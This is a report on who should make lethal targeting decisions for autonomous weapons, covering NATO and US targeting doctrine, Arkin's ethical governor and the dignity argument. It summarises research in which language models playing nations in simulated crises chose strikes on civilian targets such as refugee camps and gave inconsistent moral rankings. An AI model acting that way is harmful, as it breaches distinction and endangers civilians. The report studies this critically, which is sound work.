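# Who should make lethal targeting decisions when weapons are autonomous

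## How lethal targeting decisions are made and what autonomy changes

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Armed forces have used a few such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. Cheap computers and software that recognises objects in camera images have since made the same ability possible for small attack drones. States have argued about the consequences for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 and, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews, gave a group of government experts two more years to work on an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding.

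Much of that argument concerns law and diplomacy, but it also raises a moral question. When a weapon picks its own target, who should have judged whether the killing was right? One answer is people in the military chain of command who have trained to make that judgement. To test that answer, we need to know something about how armed forces decide on an attack today, because many people already share the decision and start on it long before anyone fires.

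### One planned air strike

The chain of command is the line of authority in armed forces along which orders pass down and responsibility passes up. Planned attacks move along it through the targeting cycle, a staged process that starts with a commander's aims, continues with choosing and vetting targets, and ends with the attack and its assessment. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) uses NATO doctrine and conversations with more than fifty practitioners to describe NATO's version of the cycle. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson, two American officers who taught international law at the US Naval War College, describe the American version, which has almost the same six phases.

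Take an invented case. A NATO coalition is at war, and the enemy supplies its front line with ammunition by rail.

In a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, where the member states sit, first decides to intervene and sets objectives, restrictions and approved target sets. These sets are broad, such as air defences or military supplies and their storage sites, and Ekelhof notes that the accompanying political guidance is often vague. Still, a type of target has political approval before any officer has looked at a particular target of that type.

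In the first phase the joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns this guidance into military aims. Here the aim is to cut the ammunition supply for a month, within a stated limit on damage to civilians. Everything later in the cycle should trace back to that aim, but it does not always do so. American air force doctrine, which Ekelhof quotes, warns that staff absorbed in daily detail can slide into "blind target servicing".

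The second phase produces the target. Analysts study the railway as a system, sometimes for months, to find the point whose loss would hurt the enemy most. They settle on a station where ammunition trains change lines. Intelligence staff then vet it by checking that the information is correct and that the station still has the function recorded in its file. Next, staff validate the target against the commander's aims and the law. Distinction, the first of the main rules of targeting law, is the legal duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. A station that serves commuters is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The staff also consider questions that are not purely legal, such as whether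 the site is politically or culturally sensitive and what would happen if it were left alone.

The air component now nominates the station for the joint target list, and working groups review the target again. It then goes to a targeting board, where the commander hears from the chief targeting officer, a political adviser if needed, representatives of the participating countries, and the legal adviser, who reviews the target and gives an opinion. The commander approves the target, rejects it or suspends it until better intelligence arrives.

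In the third phase, specialists match weapons to the target and estimate the collateral damage, or unintended harm to civilians and their property. Software has helped with both tasks for years. This phase also puts into practice the duty of precautions, the legal duty to verify targets and take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as choosing weapons and tactics that do less harm, giving warning where possible, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual, which Cherry and Johnson cite, gives the example of a railway, where cutting the line in open country may stop the trains as effectively as bombing a station near people's homes. The staff therefore bring the commander both options.

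In the fourth phase, the commander decides. Suppose the enemy could repair the open line in two days, while an attack on the station would stop the ammunition trains for a month and kill an estimated four civilians. Proportionality is the legal ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The commander must judge whether four deaths are excessive for a month without ammunition trains, and there is no table for converting one into the other. Cherry and Johnson call the assessment subjective and contextual, and hard even for the most seasoned commanders. A commander who finds the attack lawful may still decline to order it. This report uses "ethical judgement" to mean a decision of this sort, about what ought to be done, made for moral reasons, where facts and rules do not settle the matter.

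If the commander chooses the station, the target passes in the fifth phase to an air unit, which plans the mission in detail and repeats the earlier checks at closer range. The crew must find the target, fix its position, track it and confirm it before releasing the weapon. The commander's approval depends on the facts behind it, so if a passenger train pulls in, those in charge must reconsider, and they must suspend or cancel the attack if the harm would now be excessive. Under the law, they are judged only on what they knew at the time.

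In the sixth phase, assessment, staff check whether the trains have stopped and whether the attack was lawful. The commander uses the answers when setting the next aims. Checking lawfulness can be harder, because harm to civilians may not be visible from the air and finding it can require people on the ground.

Before a bomb falls, a council, a commander, analysts, lawyers and a crew have each made decisions. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. The debate about autonomous weapons is mostly about the fifth phase, when a person or machine releases a weapon, but much of the target selection happens in the second phase.

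The station strike makes targeting look more careful than it often is, because it is deliberate targeting, with time to prepare. Armed forces also attack targets that turn up unexpectedly during operations, and then a unit has to run the same checks quickly. Ekelhof points out that there is no elaborate process in self-defence.

### Where the human decision goes

Software can be part of this process without being a weapon. A decision-support system proposes, ranks or describes targets for a person, who then decides on the attack. Israel says it uses software this way. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, the Israeli military maintains that its data-processing tools help analysts cross-reference information, and that human analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them and operational commanders decide whether to strike. This official account does not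 establish how much judgement each of those people exercises.

When a weapon is autonomous, the machine selects the target instead of a person. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies the term to any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator." The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same definition. Other governments have defined the term differently. In 2018, Britain reserved it for systems that can understand higher-level intent, while China proposed covering only weapons that kill indiscriminately and that nobody can stop once started. Cherry and Johnson observe that China's definition leaves out nearly everything a military would want to build.

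Officers and engineers often use different terms, based on a "loop" of sensing, choosing and firing. With a human in the loop, the machine does its part, then waits for a person to act. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts without reporting back. These labels have no agreed legal force, but they show when the person decides, and about what.

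An interceptor drone that Ukraine's defence ministry described in June 2026, designed to bring down Shahed-type attack drones, has a human in the loop. The operator selects one incoming drone and gives the command to engage, and software handles the pursuit. The operator decides to attack a specific target at a specific moment, much as someone firing a rifle does.

In its automatic mode, Phalanx, the gun that protects American warships from missiles, searches, tracks and fires by itself, because missiles arrive too fast for a crew to deliberate over each one. Sailors who supervise it and can stop it firing are "on the loop". They made their main decision when they switched the gun to automatic, and after that they can only veto its firing. Ekelhof mentions an even clearer example in which an aircraft's crew flicks a "consent" switch at the start of the mission, and the aircraft then releases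 its defensive flares without further approval.

The usual example of a weapon with a human out of the loop is the Harpy, an Israeli munition from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radars. A commander or operator decides to send it against radars in some area, but the Harpy selects which radar to hit. The person who launched it may learn only afterwards which one it was.

Under that arrangement, the commander in the railway campaign would approve a drone of a certain model to attack ammunition trains inside a certain district for the next six hours, rather than an attack on one station. The phase-four weighing, which covered a single place, would now have to cover every train the drone might find, including one that has stopped beside a school. Unless the commander foresees such cases and sets the limits of area, time and target type tightly enough to exclude them, nobody weighs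 them.

Cherry and Johnson think commanders can draw such limits by restricting the weapon's range, hours and permitted targets, and by sending it where civilians are unlikely to be, such as the high seas or an empty desert. They doubt that machines will soon be able to assess proportionality in a dense city, and they expect commanders or operators to keep that decision. On their account, people can still make the judgement at an earlier point if the environment is simple enough. That is plausible for the Harpy, which targets radars, because radars give off a signal and are seldom civilian, but it is much less obvious for weapons that target trains or trucks.

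Part of the decision moves even earlier, to the people who authorise a type of weapon. Under the American directive, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before entering service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are weapons that, under an operator's supervision, defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define what is appropriate, and American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level depends on the setting. Many critics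 prefer a standard of meaningful human control, which requires people to have enough understanding, time and power over an attack for it to count as their decision.

The same machine can fall into more than one of these categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone. Anduril markets it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack, which puts a human in the loop. How early the person decides therefore depends partly on orders, which can change during a war.

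Even a semi-autonomous weapon can reach its target after the situation that its operator's decision was based on has changed. The Pentagon's directive allows such a weapon to engage "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not tanks of a given model in general. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the formation that the commander decided to attack no longer exists. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to the group.

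Something similar may already have killed people. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front, killing three civilians. Operators had directed it towards the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* investigation. Ukrainian specialists believe that onboard software then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that investigators found no antennas for remote control. This proves little, because a drone can also fly a preset route. The better evidence is code and stored images from an unencrypted computer module, from which the experts concluded that the system had learned to recognise and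 attack such tanks. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of this.

In most earlier drones of this kind, a person chose the target and software took over only for the last stretch of the flight. At Zaporizhzhia, if the Ukrainian interpretation is right, people decided to attack a petrol station and software then picked out the propane tanks there. The software's part in the decision was real but small, and requiring an operator to confirm the tanks might not have saved anyone.

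The case for looking beyond the weapon itself has grown since Ekelhof made it in 2018. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and times the strike should itself count as a weapon system. The timing was practical because a presidential memorandum had ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update its directive within 90 days. On this view, a decision-support system can shift the choice of targets away from people even when a person approves every attack, because that person is choosing from a list drawn up by software.

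### The argument in six steps

Autonomy changes when people decide and how much they know when they do. The following argument for keeping the ethical judgement with trained people in the chain of command is reconstructed from claims that different people defend separately.

1. Some lethal decisions turn on ethical judgement that target recognition and legal rules do not settle.
2. A machine cannot, or may not, make that judgement.
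3. So a person must make it, at a point where it still governs what the weapon attacks.
4. Someone must be answerable for the result.
5. The person who judges needs competence in ethics, which takes training.
6. Only someone with command authority can both make the judgement binding and answer for it.

The railway station example illustrates the first step. The commander had good intelligence and read the law correctly, but still had to make a choice about four lives. Someone who thinks that "excessive" has a right answer, and that careful enough rules could produce it, will reject the argument at this step and won't need the rest.

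The second step contains two claims. The first is that machines are unable to judge, which better machines might refute. Human Rights Watch (2023) lists serious ethical, legal and accountability concerns that it thinks the American directive fails to address, and its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the rules that protect civilians. The law professor Michael Schmitt replied that the 2012 report ignored likely improvements in the technology. The second claim is that it would be morally wrong to let machines judge even if they never made a mistake. The UN Secretary-General makes this claim when he speaks of a "moral red line". dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* reports his phrase and a warning from the head of the UN's disarmament research institute that the human role in targeting is shrinking fast.

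Nearly everyone accepts some version of the third step, but they disagree about what it requires. The Pentagon requires human judgement, China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that relevant weapons must remain under human control, and the ICRC wants binding rules to prohibit weapons that behave unpredictably or that target people. A commander who approves a district and a target type for six hours has exercised judgement in the Pentagon's sense, but a critic can reply that this judgement did not govern the attack that followed.

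Human Rights Watch and the UN human rights office fear an accountability gap, in which nobody can be held responsible for a wrongful killing. Cherry and Johnson see no such gap, because the law of war binds people, not weapons, and the commander's duty to spare civilians lasts until the attack is over. Both sides accept the fourth step but disagree about whether existing command arrangements already satisfy it.

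The fifth step has the weakest institutional backing. The American directive orders training programmes for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but someone can be competent with a weapon without being competent in ethics. The Pentagon office that helps to teach its guidelines on responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which draws on a review by Congress's audit agency. This poor staffing suggests that the step describes an ambition more than current practice, though it isn't evidence about whether the step is true.

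Cherry and Johnson come closest to defending the sixth step, since they make the commander responsible for approving an attack, weighing civilian harm and calling the attack off when necessary. They base this on law and authority, and do not claim that commanders are better than other people at moral reasoning. The fifth and sixth steps can therefore lead to different people. The person with the best ethical training may be a legal adviser or a chaplain who commands nobody, and the person with authority may have had very little of that training. A company that supplies the software may also want a say, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 over the use of its AI model in fully autonomous weapons. The argument must either require one person to have both competence and command, or explain how a commander can rely on someone else's competence and still be responsible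 for the decision.

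## Whether a machine can or may make the ethical judgement

An attack by the drone that hunts ammunition trains in the railway campaign involves three separate tasks: recognising a train, applying the legal rules to it (which includes noticing the school beside the track) and, if an attack would be lawful, judging whether to go ahead. People who argue about whether machines can "decide" to kill often have different tasks in mind, and a machine that recognises trains very well may be useless at judging whether to go ahead with a lawful attack.

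Machines have improved most at recognition. A tank or a radar has a shape or a signal that software can learn. People are harder, because their legal protection depends on what they are doing. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, while a civilian who joins the fighting becomes one for as long as he takes part. Recognising a lawful human target is therefore nearly the same task as applying the law. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) reports the roboticist Noel Sharkey's objection that sensors could detect that something is human but not much else. Cameras have improved since then, but a sharper picture of a man crouching by a road does not show why he is crouching.

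### A rule with a number missing

To see why the third task is different, suppose an army wrote the proportionality rule as a formula. Let C be the number of civilian deaths that staff expect from an attack, and let A be the military advantage on some agreed scale. The army allows the attack only if

C ≤ k × A

where k is the number of civilian deaths it will accept for each unit of advantage. Take an attack on a headquarters with C = 6 and A = 3. If k is 1, the rule tolerates at most three deaths and forbids the attack. If k is 3, it tolerates nine and permits the attack. The verdict flips at k = 2. This formula is only an illustration. The law contains no value for k and no scale for A.

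Software can estimate the expected civilian harm (C). It can model the blast, the strength of the walls and the number of people likely to be inside at a given hour, and it may well do this better than a staff officer. The military advantage (A) is harder to estimate because it depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. Someone has to choose k, because it expresses how many civilian deaths are acceptable for a given advantage, and no amount of data about the building or the weapon can determine that.

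Software could estimate k from records of past strikes. If a thousand records showed that commanders approved nearly every attack below two deaths per unit of advantage and refused nearly every attack above that, the software could set k at 2. This would reproduce the commanders' practice, including any habit of undervaluing foreign lives, and someone would still have to decide whether the practice was good enough to copy.

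Using the formula also means making a second, less obvious choice about risk. An attack that is certain to kill six civilians has the same C as one with a one-in-ten chance of killing sixty. Some commanders would treat the two attacks alike and others would refuse the gamble, without either group making an arithmetic error.

This supports the argument's first step, which is that some lethal decisions depend on a judgement recognition and legal rules do not settle. It does not show that a person must be present when the weapon fires, since a commander could choose k in the morning for a machine to apply all afternoon. It also does not refute the view that k has a correct value, though anyone who holds that view still has to explain how a machine would find that value.

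### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology produced the best-known design for a machine that checks its own attacks. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin predicts that robots will not behave perfectly in war but can come to behave better than human soldiers. To show how, his group built a prototype called the ethical governor, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The prototype sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out.

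When the control software proposes an attack, such as bombing a convoy, an evidence generator first turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark", and posts them where the other components can read them. Each sighting has a measure of certainty, and the target counts as identified only if that measure passes a threshold that people set before the mission.

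A component called the constraint marshaller then fetches the rules. One memory holds the laws of war, which nobody can change without special permission from two people. Another holds the rules of engagement for this mission. The constraint interpreter tests the prohibitions first, and any breach blocks the attack. It then looks for an obligation, a rule that requires force in this situation. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

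An attack that reaches this stage goes to the collateral damage estimator, which searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to anyone else. Finally, the lethality permitter either unlocks the weapons or keeps them locked. If they stay locked, the governor reports which rule prevented the attack, so that the planning software or a human commander can try something else.

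The estimator needs something like k, and the designers gave it a table with military necessity rated from one to five and collateral damage rated none, low, medium or high. A target rated one justifies no collateral damage, a two justifies low damage, a three or four medium, and a five high. The designers described these values as purely hypothetical.

They demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone aircraft in two scenarios. In one, enemy soldiers had gathered in a cemetery. The control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it under the rule about cultural landmarks. In the other, a convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected every release position from which the bomb would damage either building, found one that spared both, and permitted the attack even though people in the taxi might die. The governor worked as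 designed, but the people who filled in the table had made the judgement that a convoy with a necessity rating of two was worth the risk to the taxi's occupants.

The two runs show that software can apply rules consistently to facts it is given. They did not test whether a machine can tell soldiers from civilians, because the designers assumed that accurate identification would one day be available. The designers also invented the blast radii. Arkin calls this work "very preliminary" and counts target discrimination among the daunting problems that remain.

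Arkin's case for continuing rests largely on how people behave. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It does not get angry or frightened. It also need not suffer from scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. This may have contributed to the American cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin also cites a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Forty-five per cent of the soldiers and 60 per cent of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

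Anyone who wants people to keep the judgement has to take these figures seriously, but they are self-reports and attitudes, with no comparable data on machines. Eliminating fear and anger would remove some causes of wrongful killing, but not misidentification. The comparison also suits some decisions better than others. A soldier under fire may be in a worse state to judge than a machine, but the commander who weighed the station strike was not under fire and had time, a lawyer and a political adviser.

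### A mistake in the Khowst mountains

Ramos (2026), a former American platoon leader, describes in *We Shot the Wrong People* the kind of error that Arkin hopes to prevent, but he draws the opposite conclusion from it. In August 2009, his Army Rangers were twenty hours into a firefight on a ridge in eastern Afghanistan and had already taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. When his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of them nearly blinded by a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

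He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he would not let a machine authorise the shot in close ground combat, because "AI computes; it does not judge."

The story alone supports Arkin at least as well as it supports Ramos. The mistake was in recognizing the target, not in weighing lives, and better sensors might have prevented it, although a machine given the same intercepts and sightings could have made the same mistake. Ramos has a stronger case about a different part of the decision, which is how certain to be before acting. His evidence was incomplete, as it nearly always is in a firefight. Waiting for more certainty would have exposed his men to an enemy he believed was closing in, while acting on less would have increased the risk of shooting the wrong people. Ramos made this choice in a few moments. With the ethical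 governor, people make it before the mission by setting a certainty threshold, which, like k, no sensor can measure.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. Coffin (2019), a US Navy lawyer, reaches a similar view more systematically in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He goes through the targeting process, asks which decisions have an ethical component, and would let machines make only the others. He concludes that such machines could be lawful and useful in some wars, above all at sea against an enemy of similar strength. The formula helps explain why, because if there are no civilians near an enemy warship, C is zero and the attack passes whatever the value of k. Someone must still judge whether to kill the ship's crew at all, but a commander can do that before launch with a fairly clear idea of what the weapon will find.

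### Rules and reasons

Many philosophers think that a machine would need much more than a value for k and a threshold of certainty to make the ethical judgement. On their view, moral judgement consists largely of noticing what matters in a particular case, and no finite list of rules can capture it. The six civilians in the headquarters might be prisoners whom the enemy has locked inside, or refugees whom the commander promised safe passage yesterday. A programmer could add a clause about prisoners and another about promises, but the next case would depend on something else. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser brought this idea, known as the anti-codifiability thesis, into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2015.

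Bellaby points out that somebody has to choose a moral theory before anyone can write the rules. A Kantian programmer would write absolute prohibitions, while a utilitarian would weigh harms against benefits, so their machines would treat the taxi differently. The just war tradition is more widely accepted as a guide to political violence, but Bellaby doubts that even the law derived from it is detailed enough to serve as a program.

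Holding fire in every case the rules do not cover, as a defender of the governor might propose, would make up for missing rules only if the machine could detect those cases. Arkin's design leans toward this approach, because its default is to hold fire. But a program with no rule about promises has nothing to indicate that a promise matters, so it would detect six civilians and proceed. Holding fire can also do harm, for instance when the target is about to shell a town.

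Another answer is that armies already try to write down good judgement in advance, as rules of engagement, and they keep these rules even though they are incomplete. But soldiers are also supposed to notice when following a rule would be monstrous, and the dispute is over whether a machine can do this too.

The best reply to the anti-codifiability thesis is that software no longer depends on rules that somebody has written. Today's language models learn from enormous numbers of examples, a little as people do, so such a system might acquire good moral judgement even if the thesis is true. The thesis is therefore a strong objection to the ethical governor but a much weaker one to learned systems, whose judgement researchers have to test.

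Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offer a second argument, meant to apply even to a machine that always reaches the right verdict. Their example is a soldier who hates an ethnic group and enlists because the war lets him kill its members legally, though he shoots only lawful targets. Most people feel that something is still wrong with his killings, and what is wrong must lie in his reasons. A machine has no reasons, so even when it spares a school, it does not do so because children matter. Its killings would therefore lack something that a decent soldier's have, even if both hit the same targets.

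Having no reasons may not be as bad as having hateful ones. A guided missile has no reasons either, and people look instead at the reasons of whoever launched it. If a commander releases a drone for good reasons, perhaps those are the ones that count. The three philosophers can respond that the commander had reasons for attacking ammunition trains in general but none for attacking this particular train beside a school. The strength of that response depends on how much the commander foresaw. Even if a machine's lack of reasons is a moral flaw, saving lives may matter more. Civilians near the front would probably accept a machine without motives if it killed fewer of them, and it isn't obvious that they would be wrong.

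Bellaby's own argument depends on the difference between acting autonomously and having autonomy. A weapon acts autonomously when it runs without supervision inside a framework that people gave it. Any ethics it displays belongs to those people, however much of its behaviour it has learned. To have autonomy, a machine would need to reflect on its instructions and be able to reject them. Such a machine might count as an ethical agent, but Bellaby thinks it would be too unpredictable to be useful as a weapon.

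Bellaby's claim about existing weapons fits the governor well, since the governor's moral content came from a table. His claim about future machines is weaker. Good officers can reflect on their orders and refuse unlawful ones, and armies still find them predictable enough to arm. Bellaby needs to show that a reflective machine could not be as predictable. He also needs to show that a person's upbringing and military training leave room for real judgement, and that a machine's training never could.

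### How language models handle moral choices

Language models are worth testing because nobody wrote out their moral rules and because armed forces are buying them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts that bring models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta into planning and decision support. These models are the nearest thing to a general-purpose machine judge, though they are not autonomous weapons, because they would advise people, at least at first.

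Large language models often give sensible answers to moral questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) examines whether those answers come from weighing wrongs against each other. If they do, a model's choices should at least fit a ranking. The paper illustrates this with three military targets of equal value. Attacking the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking the second would damage an ally's tanks, and attacking the third would destroy a religious site. If a model rates the first attack as worse than the second, the second as worse than the third, and the third as worse than the first, no set of numbers can express how bad each one is. The model's judgements of harm then could not be used consistently in a formula like C ≤ k × A.

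Wasson and colleagues asked five models to pick the worse of two wrongs from short descriptions, none specifically military, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. Each model completed twelve sets of these choices, sixty in all. In 36 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking in which the model gave the higher-ranked wrong a probability of at least 50%. Only eight sets met a 90% threshold. Presenting the same pairs in reverse order should make no moral difference, but it changed the ranking or the pattern of contradictions in 26 of 30 comparisons.

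Averaging hid these inconsistencies. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers, four of the five models seemed to have stable and nearly identical moral rankings, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least serious. Most people in an earlier study put those two in the same places. Yet for three of the models, the pooled ranking matched none of the individual sets of answers behind it. An army that tested a model by its average answers could conclude that the model had sound values and still get different verdicts depending on which target the operator typed first.

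An important limit of the study is that the models had to answer at once, without the step-by-step reasoning that current systems can do. Models that reason first sometimes reach other conclusions. People, like the models, are also sensitive to the order of options. The result is therefore good evidence that decent answers do not prove moral competence, but weak evidence about what the best models could do if they reasoned before answering.

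Drinkall's own experiment is closer to war. He had language models play nations in 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three models. Each crisis lasted 14 turns, and on each turn a nation could take up to three actions from a menu of 30. The actions ranged from diplomatic messages to strikes on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

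| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

These were failures at the second task. Bombing a refugee camp as such breaches the rule of distinction whatever the value of k, and recognising this requires no delicate moral judgement.

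Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target a notional death toll taken from past conflicts, for example 30 for a railway station. The average toll of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This may reflect a growing tolerance of civilian deaths. However, the simulation put no value on military advantage, so its results cannot show whether the models accepted more deaths for the same advantage or treated strikes as more advantageous as the war went on.

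Half the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have pushed the models towards violence. He compared the models with one another, not with officers, and all three are now old. Better tests are on the way. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) base their test on anonymised historical conflicts and warn that nobody should use it for real operations.

A current model with time to reason might do much better on all of this. Even if it did, and its rankings were stable and its targets lawful, a commander who let it choose k would still be deciding that its k was acceptable, which requires a moral view of his own. He might also stop checking, a familiar danger with reliable machines.

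### The dignity argument

That leaves the claim that machines *may* not judge, however good they become. Its best-known version comes from Christof Heyns, who was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings. In a 2016 speech, which the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes, Heyns said that people whom a machine selects "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons", because no human being has deliberated enough about whether there was another way out. The argument can be set out like this:

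1. It matters morally how someone comes to be killed, including how the decision was reached, as well as whether the killing was permissible.
2. A killing respects a person's dignity only if a human being has deliberated about using force against that person.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks someone, no human being has done so.
4. The killing therefore violates that person's dignity, even if the person was a lawful target and the machine made no mistake.

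The first premise is plausible. If a court decided cases by tossing a coin and, by luck, got every verdict right, the defendants would still have a complaint.

The second premise is much harder to defend. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who campaigns against autonomous weapons, distinguishes whether a computer can make life-and-death decisions acceptably from whether it ought to make them at all. Coffin objects that Asaro never names the duty that a computer would breach. Heyns suggests one, the duty to consider whether force can be avoided. But that duty applies mainly to policing, where officers must treat killing as a last resort. In war, soldiers may generally attack enemy combatants without first looking for a less violent option. Defenders of the premise must therefore argue that combatants are owed more moral consideration than the law of war usually grants them. They may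 be right, but their objection would then also apply to much of ordinary warfare.

Landmines are a useful test of the argument. Whoever lays a mine does not know who will step on it or when, so nobody deliberates about the victim, and the argument condemns the mine. Many people will welcome that result, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but the ban is poor evidence for the premise. As the ICRC describes it, the campaign against mines drew on the carnage they caused among civilians, and earlier weapons bans also rested on the weapons' effects. Coffin thinks the comparison with autonomous weapons fails because a mine merely reacts to pressure, which leaves the whole ethical burden with the person who lays it, while an autonomous weapon takes over part of the decision. That distinction seems to matter less to the person who is killed, since nobody has considered him in either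 case.

Artillery is a harder case for the dignity argument. A gun crew that shells a trench does not know who is in it and does not consider them individually. If dignity requires deliberation about each individual, artillery violates it, and so does nearly every weapon that kills from a distance. Few opponents of autonomous weapons accept that conclusion. If dignity requires only deliberation about a particular group at a particular place and time, artillery meets the requirement. But then a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against one trench for the next ten minutes may meet it too, which would make the third premise false in his case. The commander who releases a drone over a district for six hours has a much weaker claim to have met it, because he has approved a description that many different people might come to fit.

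The argument better supports a rule about how closely a human decision must connect to the people it kills than a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets. The ICRC comes close to this view. It reports that some experts doubt that there is a clear point at which the decision passes from person to machine, and it finds the ethical concerns most acute for weapons that target people directly. That view could allow a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

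The hardest case for the dignity argument is a machine that errs less than soldiers do. Suppose that in a thousand comparable attacks soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians and a machine would kill four. Someone who thinks dignity absolutely bars machines from making these choices must send the soldiers and accept six more civilian deaths. Someone who treats dignity as one serious consideration among others can prefer the soldiers when the difference is small, but must accept the machine once the difference is large enough. The ICRC answers that claims of lower risk lack supporting evidence and depend on the context, whereas dignity is a universal concern. The first point is fair for today's weapons, but it does not answer the hypothetical, which assumes that the machine is better.

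There may often be no need to choose between human and machine judgement. Arkin's governor can only block an attack that something else has proposed, so a person could decide to attack and the governor could block it. Ramos wants a similar arrangement, with software that flags contradictions and a person who authorises the shot. This could capture much of the gain in accuracy without letting a machine begin a killing. It fails where no person can act in time, but the usual example is missile defence, where the dignity argument is weakest anyway.

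### What the public accepts

The ICRC also appeals to public opinion, and the Martens Clause gives it a legal reason to do so. Under the clause, which has appeared in treaties on the law of war since 1899, people whom no treaty protects are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon can be illegal on that ground alone, but if the clause has any force, public opinion matters. Opponents of autonomous weapons have often pointed to polls. Coffin cites one that Ipsos ran for Human Rights Watch and published in January 2019. Across 26 countries, 61 per cent of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and two-thirds of those opposed said that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill.

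More recent evidence is less one-sided. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. That last use was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89).

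Respondents' general view of AI predicted their answers best. Those who expected AI to benefit society were much more willing to accept its military uses, and those with hawkish views on foreign policy were also more willing, though to a lesser extent. Rejecting lethal autonomy on principle had almost no connection with support for military AI as a whole, but respondents who rejected it were less likely to accept the fully autonomous system. Even for that system, general optimism about AI was about four times as strongly linked to their answers as this objection was.

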